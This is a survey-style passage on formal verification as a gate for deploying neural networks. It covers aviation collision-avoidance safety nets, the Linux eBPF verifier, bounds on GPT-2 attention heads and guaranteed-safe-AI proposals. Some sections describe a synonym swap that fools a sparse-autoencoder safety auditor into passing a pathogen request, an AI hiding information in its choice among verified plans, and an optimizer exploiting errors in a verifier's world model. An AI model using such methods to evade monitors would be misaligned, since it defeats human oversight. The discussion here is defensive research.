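Developers often update deployed networks to make them faster, to repair a fault, or because the verdict on the last version was "unknown". Any change to the weights invalidates the old proofs, but a verifier can reuse much of the work behind them. Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that stores the splits from the original branch-and-bound proof and uses them as a starting point for verifying the updated network.

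In the paper's example with four ReLU neurons, verifying a slightly altered network from scratch takes nine bounds and four splits, as many as the original proof. Starting from the five final cases of the old proof takes five bounds and no new splits. IVAN also moves the most useful splits to the front and drops those that helped little, which leaves three bounds to compute. It computes every bound on the new weights, so reusing poor splits from the old proof can waste time but cannot make a false property look true.

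The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu, with a best case of 43 times. These gains are useful, but they do not change what is feasible. With a 2.4 times speedup, the 22-hour stability proof for a small drone would still take about nine hours. The method also assumes that the new network has the same layers and neurons as the old one.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers cases where the network stays fixed but the property or input region changes, for instance when a developer restricts the operating conditions. While it searches, a verifier finds combinations of active and inactive neurons that cannot lead to a violation. A combination ruled out throughout a region is also ruled out in every smaller region inside it, so the verifier can skip that combination the next time.

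Teams that release new models daily or weekly usually automate their release checks. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a gate for such a pipeline. Each safety claim becomes a record with a metric, a value, a link to the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to one exact file, so a proof about last week's network can't be used for this week's. When a component changes, the pipeline rechecks only the claims that depend on it. It then compares the results with a written policy and returns "go" or "no go".

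Zhao illustrates the scheme with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The team merges 8,000 documents that are 95 percent accurate with 2,000 that are 80 percent accurate, and the pipeline calculates the merged collection's accuracy as 92 percent without measuring it. After release, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. The policy requires an alert at 3 percent and a rollback above 4 percent, so the pipeline restores the previous version. Because this is a worked example and not an experiment, it gives no evidence of how often such a gate would be wrong.

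Averaging is reasonable for the accuracy of documents but would be a mistake for proofs. After even 1 percent more training, every "proved" that depends on the weights has to go back to "unknown" until a verifier has run again. For a daily release, verification has to fit into less than a day. The 186 ACAS Xu questions fit, with total limits of six hours, but the drone proof would take almost the whole day. Restoring the previous version is a sensible fallback only if that version passed the gate and is still suitable for current conditions.

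The basic scheme doesn't provide for an "unknown", since it works best with evidence that is certain and measurable. Zhao suggests extending it with ranges of values and a choice between assuming the worst value and referring the case to a person. Assuming the worst means refusing deployment whenever the verdict is "unknown". Referral allows releases to continue, but it scales badly. With 186 properties and a 1 percent rate of "unknown", a team that releases daily would send its reviewers about two undecided properties every day, and each might need a specialist to judge whether the undecided inputs can occur.

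## Gates that already refuse what they cannot prove

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, only if a verifier first proves them safe. It rejects a program when the proof fails, even if the program is harmless. Aviation regulators have not gone as far with neural networks. They treat proof as one kind of evidence among several, and their published guidance sets no rule for an inconclusive result. Some engineers have instead designed systems in which a trusted fallback takes over the decision when the result is "unknown".

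### A network that estimates bearing life

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, or ForMuLA. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for evidence that a trained network does what its developers intended. The test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA says these estimates help with maintenance on the ground, so a wrong one would not directly steer an aircraft.

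Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists the properties as stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability here is close to local robustness. Around a known set of readings x₀, it has the form

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ,

where f(x) is the estimated life and δ the largest acceptable change. Cofer uses "robustness" for something else, the network's response to inputs near the edge of its intended operating range. Monotonicity concerns the course of a reading over time. As the signs of wear grow, the estimated life should not rise.

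Ideally, a proof of stability would cover every possible set of readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced that global requirement with local properties around the points of a test dataset. A bearing whose readings resemble none of those points therefore has no proof, and they left open how closely the local proofs approximate the global requirement.

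The verification first bounded the network's outputs and then used simulation to search for counterexamples, so a property could still end as "unknown". In ForMuLA, the engineers used statistical methods alongside the proofs, and EASA's summary says that formal tools still need to handle larger networks. ForMuLA was a research project, so nobody had to decide whether an undecided property should keep the estimator out of service.

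### A lookup table for the unproved regions

One design for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, specifies what happens when verification returns "unknown". The system's lookup tables need about four gigabytes of memory, more than aircraft computers usually have. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) replaced the tables with neural networks, but kept the parts of the tables covering any region where they could not prove that a network agrees with the tables.

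A table lists an advisory for each point on a grid, and neighbouring grid points form the corners of a box. Let T(b) be the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners of box b, and N(b) the set that the network can give anywhere in the box. The property is

N(b) ⊆ T(b).

If the advisory at every corner of a box is "weak left", the network must output "weak left" throughout the box. If some corners have "weak left" and others have "strong left", it may output either. The table allows only one advisory in 87 percent of the boxes.

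DeepPoly, one of the fast methods based on linear bounds, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes for each network design. Running two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly had left "unknown" then took 48 to 63 hours. Any box that still had no proof went into the "safety net", the stored extract of the table. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table's advisory; otherwise it runs the network.

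This design treats "violated" and "unknown" alike, and in either case storing the corner points of a box takes 24 bytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole safety net took up 162 kilobytes for one network design and 39 for another. Falsely refusing one box therefore uses very little memory, whereas a gate for the whole system would have kept the network out of the aircraft.

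DeepPoly quickly proved the property in boxes where one advisory was clearly better than the rest. The boxes that needed the slower tools lay mostly where the system orders the aircraft to turn away, so "unknown" was most common where a wrong advisory would be most dangerous. A developer who reports only the overall share of proved boxes would hide this pattern.

The proofs also cover only part of the problem. Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that they had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. They say these speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for all speeds. If both speeds could vary, there would be about 36.8 billion boxes, and at the same rate the slower tools would need more than 600 years of computing. The restriction was necessary in 2021, though current verifiers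 are much faster on networks of this kind and many machines could share the work.

The design has a clear advantage over the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked for the same system. Damour and colleagues consider those properties too few for certification and note that none is explicitly linked to the official standard. Agreement with the tables can serve as a complete requirement because authorities have already recognised the tables. Few other applications have such a requirement, least of all image recognition.

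Even with a complete requirement, Damour and colleagues supplemented proof with simulated encounters that compare the new design with the original tables. They included these in their 120-element argument for certification because authorities may want further assurance about a component whose inner workings nobody can trace.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues built a similar design without a verifier. They used simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system, ran the networks on every point of the grid, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

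| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both versions would fit on a recent flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. A less accurate network would need more corrections, making the system larger, but the system would still match the table.

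Running a network on a point always gives an answer, so this method never ends in "unknown". But the guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system replaces each reading with the nearest grid value. The horizontal version has 41 values for each angle. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system may choose its advisory using an angle more than 4 degrees from the real one. The boxes of Damour and colleagues also cover the points in between, which is the main benefit of their 48 hours or more of verification.

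Correction tables can also outgrow the available memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. If there were still 40 networks and they erred on 0.35 percent of the points, the corrections would take about 3.5 gigabytes, nearly seven times the memory of that flight computer. This assumes 21 bytes per correction, enough for five readings and an advisory. Better networks or tighter packing could reduce the total, but at full scale the fallback might again be too big for the aircraft.

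Where no table exists, the fallback can be a conventional program. Cofer describes engineers using the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that plans avoidance manoeuvres. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Collins also demonstrated a system with a network planner and a backup planner, in which a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and selects a plan. The trials included a deliberately defective network. In such a system, designers can use the verifier's findings to work out what the backup has to handle, and a violation need not end the project.

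### What aviation authorities require in 2026

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper. In the second issue, from 2024, EASA asks developers to bound how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data, to check the trained network against its requirements, and to show that it is stable and robust across its whole operating range. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical tests alone cannot satisfy these objectives.

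Proof is one way to meet some of the objectives. Cofer says that ForMuLA proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a route that an authority expects to accept without ruling out others. But Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA had not yet issued regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use. Proof was therefore not compulsory, and no rule required refusal when the result was "unknown". In 2022 EASA also launched MLEAP, a project under the European Union's research programme Horizon Europe. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the project was meant to recommend methods and tools, and EASA expected ForMuLA to feed into it.

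EASA is turning the guidance into regulation. Its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists the steps so far. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems, and opened it for comment for ten weeks. A second regulatory proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation, but the September list does not include it.

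The September paper does not mention formal proof. The evidence it names includes requirements, validation, robustness testing and monitoring in service, and it recommends matching the amount of evidence to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. That is a reason not to set the same gate for every system. An undecided property could be acceptable in a maintenance aid but not in a collision-avoidance system. EASA also suggests that an AI-based tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. The same reasoning would favour verifiers that produce proof certificates, which can be checked independently.

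In parallel, a joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is preparing an industry standard under the names ARP6983 and ED-324 (AS6983 in earlier drafts). Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026. According to Cofer's outline of a 2023 draft, the developer has to show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour. The outline divides this requirement into generalisation, stability and robustness, and does not prescribe proof.

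Cofer proposes that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions if the developer rules out unintended behaviour by formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. If a verifier run was inconclusive, the developer would need another of these kinds of evidence. Complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives in any of these ways. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, black-box tests of the network might be enough.

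The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, according to Christensen and colleagues. Its 2023 research report, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, works towards certification based on "overarching properties", in which the applicant argues for a few general claims about the system instead of following a fixed list of development steps. The argument can include a proof but does not have to. Formal methods are similarly optional for conventional aviation software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for that software, explains how developers can use them as part of their evidence.

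### How the kernel's verifier works

The eBPF verifier is much stricter. eBPF programs run in the kernel, where they process network traffic or observe the running system, among other things. A faulty program could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, so the verifier checks every program when a user tries to load it.

According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier makes two passes. In the first, it follows the possible paths through the program and rejects unbounded loops, jumps outside the program, and unreachable instructions. It also rejects programs too large to analyse, with a limit of 4,096 instructions for ordinary users and a million for privileged ones.

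In the second pass, the verifier simulates the program for whole sets of values at once. It records whether each register holds a number or a pointer to memory, and it keeps limits on each number. Suppose a program reads byte i of a 16-byte buffer, where i comes from a network packet. Without a check, i could be anything, so the verifier rejects the read. If the program first checks that i is from 0 to 15, the verifier records those limits on the branch where the check succeeds and accepts the read there.

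These limits work much like interval bounds on a neural network and are loose for the same reason. *Keel* (2026) attributes many rejections of safe programs to the verifier's "non-relational" records, which describe each value separately and lose the connections between values. Interval bounds on the toy network h₁ − h₂ were loose because they also treated h₁ and h₂ separately.

The verifier can also miss a contradiction between two facts about one number. Suppose that a program computes

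x = (y & 8) + 1,

where "& 8" keeps only the binary digit of y that is worth 8. The result is always 1 or 9. The program then has a branch for values of x from 2 to 8, and in that branch it reads through an invalid pointer. No run can ever enter the branch, so the program is safe.

The verifier stores what it can infer about the binary digits of x separately from the range of x. On this branch, the digits allow 1 or 9 and the range is 2 to 8. No number satisfies both conditions, but comparing the end points reveals no conflict, since 1 is below 8 and 9 is above 2. If the verifier checks no further, it explores the branch, finds the invalid read and rejects the program.

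*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because it explores impossible branches. Such code arises when programmers add checks for errors that cannot occur, or when a compiler combines several pieces of code. The paper's improved verifier drops a branch if no number satisfies both conditions, and it accepted all five programs.

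On 5,563 standard test configurations, the improved verifier gave exactly the same verdicts as the old one, probably because of how the configurations were selected. They include 1,820 valid test programs, 1,514 that a verifier ought to reject, and 2,229 configurations from Cilium, a networking project whose developers have already made their code acceptable to the verifier. Safe programs that the verifier refuses rarely survive in such a collection. The same bias would affect a gate for neural networks. If developers abandon or alter the systems it refuses, its record of approved systems will be little help in estimating how often it refuses safe ones.

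### What the gate costs its users

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to get eBPF programs past the verifier. The changes come from Cilium, from Katran, which distributes network traffic among servers, and from Aya, a set of tools for writing eBPF programs. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe but was rejected because the verifier's checks were faulty or too strict.

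The most common remedy, in 27 of the 72 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, which stores frequently requested data inside the kernel, had to split their code into seven programs that call one another. Such changes don't make the program safer, since the original was already safe, and they make the code harder to follow.

Other rejections were caused by the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into the instructions that the verifier checks. Many eBPF programs pass only when compiled with one particular optimisation setting. The verifier can therefore accept or refuse the same source code depending on how it was compiled, just as two neural networks with identical behaviour can get different verdicts. *SafeBPF* mentions a proposal to build the verifier into the compiler, but notes that this would be hard to maintain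 because eBPF changes quickly.

The 72 changes show that experienced teams keep running into false refusals and usually respond by changing the program until the verifier accepts it. The rate of false refusals cannot be calculated from them, because nobody counted the programs that passed at the first attempt or the projects that developers gave up.

Finding the right change can be difficult. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections. In 47 percent of them, the kernel returned only a general code for an invalid argument. One error message could have as many as nine causes. Ten of the 12 kinds of cause they identified are specific to eBPF, so general programming experience is of limited help.

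They also found that a message typically identifies the instruction where verification stopped, although the real problem may lie much earlier. In the buffer example, a program might check i correctly and then, several steps later, change it so that the verifier can no longer determine the limits of i, but the error appears only at the read. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that uses the verifier's log to find where the program had the required proof and where it lost it. They also assembled 75 repair tasks to measure how well language models can fix rejected programs.

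A developer would need similar help when a verifier returns "unknown" for a neural network. The verifier could report which part of the input region remains undecided and which neurons make the bounds loose there. The developer might then see where to retrain the network or use a fallback, though no single instruction would be the cause.

### Errors in the gate, and pressure to change it

A gate that refuses everything unproved can still accept something unsafe. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that a logical error in the verifier can let an unsafe or malicious program through. One risk comes from a shortcut that the verifier needs for speed. When an earlier analysis seems to cover the values at some point in the program, the verifier skips the rest of that path. If the earlier analysis did not cover them, the skipped part may contain the fault.

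The same survey reports that the verifier rejects many valid programs if it is too cautious, and that developers keep changing it to accommodate new uses. Each release adds to a codebase that is already large and hard to check, so efforts to reduce false refusals can cause false passes, even when nobody means to relax the safety rule.

Proof certificates can let a system accept more programs without complicating its main verifier. *Keel* describes two projects, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the kernel can accept a program together with a proof of a fact that its own analysis could not establish. The kernel then only has to check the proof. It could accept thousands of safe programs that it had previously rejected, without relaxing its safety requirement.

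*Keel* describes the kernel's proof checkers in formal mathematical terms and reports 13 previously unknown bugs in them, some of which could lead the kernel to accept unsafe programs. It also presents a new checker, proved correct in the proof assistant Lean, that reads the same certificates as BCF's checker. A checker for neural network certificates can likewise be much simpler than a verifier and still be wrong, so a gate that depends on one should use a checker that has itself been proved correct.

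### Where the comparison with neural networks fails

The kernel's gate is tolerable largely because programmers can rewrite the code it refuses. They can add a check, split a program, or rearrange a calculation. The developer of a neural network usually cannot edit a few weights and know what else will change, so they normally retrain it. Christensen and colleagues needed 77 and 269 hours of training for the two simplified collision-avoidance systems. A gate that made developers retrain a network many times would take far more time than one that makes programmers rearrange their code.

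The eBPF verifier also has simpler properties to prove. Every program must stop, and it must not misuse the kernel's memory. The kernel's developers set these conditions for everyone, so a programmer cannot get a proof by choosing a smaller radius or fewer starting states. But the proof does not show that the program is useful. A program meant to filter out harmful traffic can pass even if it blocks all traffic. Most of the danger from a neural network in a vehicle or a clinic comes from wrong decisions, which are much harder to specify.

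The harms and benefits of refusal also differ. A faulty eBPF program could endanger everything on a machine, while refusing one usually means some extra work for its developer. Refusing a neural network may deprive people of a better system altogether. Requests for exceptions are therefore more likely, and a human authority, unlike the kernel's verifier, can grant them.

Privileged Linux users can bypass the eBPF verifier by loading ordinary kernel modules, which it does not check. A strict rule on one route into a system can thus push people tired of refusals towards a less protected route. A gate for neural networks would face the same problem if developers could avoid it by relabelling the component or replacing the network with unverified conventional code.

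## Large models and the proposal to require proofs of powerful AI

No published proof shows that a complete large language model behaves safely, so a strict gate like the Linux kernel's would currently block every such model. The most ambitious verification work is on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million parameters, and most of that work covers single components. Some researchers propose requiring a proof about each plan the network produces instead of a proof about the network itself. Those proofs are much easier to find, but they require someone to write down how the world works and what counts as harm.

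### Why attention loosens bounds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query q. For each token j that it can read, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It then calculates

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₗ exp(sₗ), y = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

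where d is the length of the query. The score sⱼ measures how well a key matches the query. The softmax turns the scores into weights aⱼ that add up to 1, and the output y is the weighted average of the values.

The product in the score is hard to bound because both factors change with the input. Suppose q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t are single numbers, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between q and k and gives a range from 0.81 to 1.21. Linear bounds are much tighter, but any linear upper bound that holds for all q and k in their ranges still allows a product of 1.01.

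A verifier gets looser bounds on the softmax if it ignores that the attention weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first token always gets the most attention.

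Verifiers lose information in a similar way when they bound layer normalization, which rescales each token's numbers before they enter a head in GPT-2. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation. For the pair (a, −a), with a between 1 and 3, the result is always (1, −1), but a verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 1/3 to 3 for the first number. Normalization does limit how loose the bounds need to be, since no number in a normalized list of length n can be larger than √(n − 1). For GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per token, this limit is about 27.7, while a typical value is around 1.

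*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, not the softmax, makes an attention head's exact worst case hard to compute. The problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary and the tokens range over boxes, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the query is fixed. The worst case can also be computed exactly for any query when the permitted changes are a list of alternative tokens. Real changes to a text are of this kind, but the result covers only one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads across 12 layers.

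Verifiers usually bound one operation at a time. Ataei shows that they add up the worst cases of all the operations, although no single input may cause them all. A method that bounds the whole attention head at once gave tighter results than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Other recent papers that focus on these products include *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues).

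Ataei's method also bounds its own error, which could make an "unknown" result more informative. Suppose a property requires an output of at most 0.7 and the verifier's upper bound is 0.9. An ordinary verifier can only return "unknown". But if the bound is known to be at most 0.1 too high, the output must reach at least 0.8 for some input, so the property is false.

### What the results on GPT-2 cover

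Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the input embeddings can change by up to 0.002. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared that token with only the 20 tokens that scored highest on the original text, and for 20 inputs when they compared it with all of the roughly 50,000 tokens.

These certificates are not strict proofs, because the calculation includes an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and then double for safety. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and radius, on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none. This is good evidence, but it would not satisfy a deployment rule that requires a sound verifier. The regions are also tiny. A change of 0.002 is at most about 7 percent of the way to the nearest different token, so the region around a sentence contains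 no other sentence.

The same team checked whether each head keeps giving the most attention to the same token. The table compares the share of cases they certified with the share in which an attack failed to change which token that was. No verifier could certify more than the second share.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Withstood attack | Certified by CROWN | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
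| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 2,700 |

In the first layer of the small model, the method comes close to the limit. In the second layer, it falls 30 points short. In the medium model (355 million parameters), it falls 50 points short even at half the radius. The medium model has less than three times as many parameters as the small one, but each input takes over 100 times as long.

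Researchers can still use such certificates to correct their beliefs about a model's internals. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, one kept its focus in all 60 prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried, while the other did so in only one prompt.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions built from real rewordings, but verify one layer at a time. They study the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal state into a short list of labelled features. A safety auditor might block a request because features about growing a pathogen are active. In one of their examples, replacing a word in such a request with a synonym changes the active features to ones about workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through.

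They measure how far such a translation can be trusted by joining it to the original layer and using a verifier to bound the difference between the two over a whole region. Training with the set-based loss described earlier reduced this bound by about 90 percent for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 under rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changes its predicted next token in 21 percent of the cases where a synonym replaces a single word. A gate that required stable predictions would therefore often return "violated" for GPT-2, even with a better verifier.

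A proof for one layer applies to real text only if the internal state the text produces is certain to lie in the region the verifier examined. Ladner and Althoff built the regions from sampled states, so they cannot guarantee this. They propose to guarantee it by proving that every output a layer can produce from its region falls inside the next layer's region. In the sixth layer, the region they could verify was five times too small for this.

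More hardware would help with only part of the problem. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the verifier α,β-CROWN over two graphics processors. Dividing both the weights and the calculation cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but forced the verifier to use interval bounds for some neurons. On a six-layer network, this changed the final bounds by up to 792, making them useless. Dividing only the storage of the weights left every bound unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. They used this second method to finish a proof for a large image classifier, but did not try language models. GPT-2 small's weights take only about half a gigabyte, so loose bounds are a bigger obstacle than memory for that model.

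Another approach is to prove that a small part of a network accounts for what the whole network does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for such parts, called circuits, in image models. They require that

for every z in the region, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_G is the full network and f_C the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values. The verifier checks the two side by side as one larger network with a shared input. A simple algorithm starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

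A proved circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose that three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1, and the network combines them by exclusive or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the network's output is x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues describe methods that give stronger guarantees of minimality but require more computation. Unlike proved circuits, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after even minute changes to the input. A proved circuit shows which parts of the network matter near certain images, but it does not reduce the computation needed to verify the network, because every check includes the full network.

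None of these results bounds harmful conduct. If GPT-2's most likely next token begins a harmful answer, a certificate guarantees only that it still does so after a tiny change to the input. Longer answers are harder to certify. If each token had an independent 40 percent chance of being certified, the chance of certifying ten in a row would be about 1 in 9,500. Small models can also be difficult to verify, as the competition's small vision transformers show.

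### Proving how often a transformer is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy. Trying every input is impossible for a useful language model, so they looked for shorter proofs.

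The shorter proofs depend on understanding how the network does the task. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore focus on inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other) and take the worst case over everything else.

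| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |
| The 70.2% proof, with approximate attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. Shortening it further loses much more. Some proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations. The resulting errors look like noise and have little effect in practice, but a proof must allow for all of them pushing the answer in the wrong direction at once. Gross and colleagues see this accumulation of errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs. It would presumably be worse in a model with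 hundreds of heads.

This kind of guarantee suits a deployment gate better than local robustness does, because it covers every input rather than only small regions around examples. It also requires a formula for the right answer. Such a formula is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a helpful and harmless reply. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions later work on compact proofs by Wu and co-authors and by Jaburi and co-authors. It presents the method as a way to judge explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. For now, this use is more realistic than approving models.

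### From the network to its plans

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality or beyond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, describes a general design with three parts. A world model describes what could happen after each action the AI system takes. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the system's proposed actions or plans against both, and only those that pass can affect the world.

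In symbols, let s be the current situation, u the proposed plan, M a set of possible descriptions of the world, and δ an acceptable level of risk. A typical requirement is

for every m in M, Pₘ(the specification fails | s, u) ≤ δ.

Suppose an AI system decides how many megawatts u to send through part of a power grid. The specification is that the load on one line never exceeds 100 megawatts. The world model gives the load as 0.6u + w, where w is local demand and ranges from 20 to 45. With u = 80, the load lies between 68 and 93, so the verifier proves the plan safe. With u = 95, the load could reach 102, so the system rejects the plan and uses a fallback. The proof uses no facts about the network that proposed the plan, so the network's size and attention heads don't affect the proof.

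This approach still blocks whatever it cannot verify, but an "unknown" result blocks one plan instead of a whole model. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests combining it with the Simplex design described earlier. The verifier then only has to show that a simpler controller could still recover after the AI system's next steps. A monitor compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the simpler controller if they diverge.

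An untrustworthy AI system might still do harm through its choice among acceptable plans. If 1,024 plans pass, the choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is also unique. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker requirement would limit how many bits the choice can carry.

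In Ammann's proposal, a guarantee may be a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, or a calculation that would approach the true limit if it ran long enough. Neither provides certainty. The proposal covers only AI systems dangerous enough that people should not interact with them directly, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. The method would contain such a system without changing its goals.

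### Is a proof about a model a proof about the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that mathematical proofs concern symbols, whereas the threats are physical. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had a formal guarantee against certain programming faults, but the guarantee did not cover the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 percent. Self-driving cars have had far more investment, and they also come without a proof that they won't crash.

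Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but replies that the model need not be exact. It only has to include everything that could really happen, and it may also include things that could not. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without anyone knowing the temperature. Engineers design bridges in a similar way, using approximate models whose limits they know and adding a safety margin, and those bridges rarely fall.

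The reply is logically correct, but no verifier can check that the model includes everything that could happen. Optimization makes this problem more serious. If the AI system in the grid example gains from sending more power, it will choose the largest u that the verifier accepts, about 91.7. If the true load is 0.65u + w, the load can then reach 104.6. A system that chose a modest u would have been safe despite the same error. An AI system that searches for the best permitted plan tends to end up where the margin is smallest, and a capable one could deliberately look for errors in the model. The monitor Ammann recommends would catch an error that develops slowly, but not one that does all its damage in a single step.

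Dickson next objects that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A comment on Dickson's post calls the objection a straw man, because the proposal was to prove narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens.

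Ammann also proposes a narrower test. A virus has to enter a human cell, so one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the cell's surface and reject any sequence that might get in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a false refusal one expects from a cautious model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers biological proofs of this kind far beyond current science, partly because they would require quantum chemistry and because much of the RNA in humans is still unexplained. Dickson's own post also reveals a gap in the test. Someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, so the sequence would never have to enter a cell by itself. A proof that a synthesizer cannot make any sequence on a fixed list is much more realistic, but it does not cover unlisted dangerous sequences.

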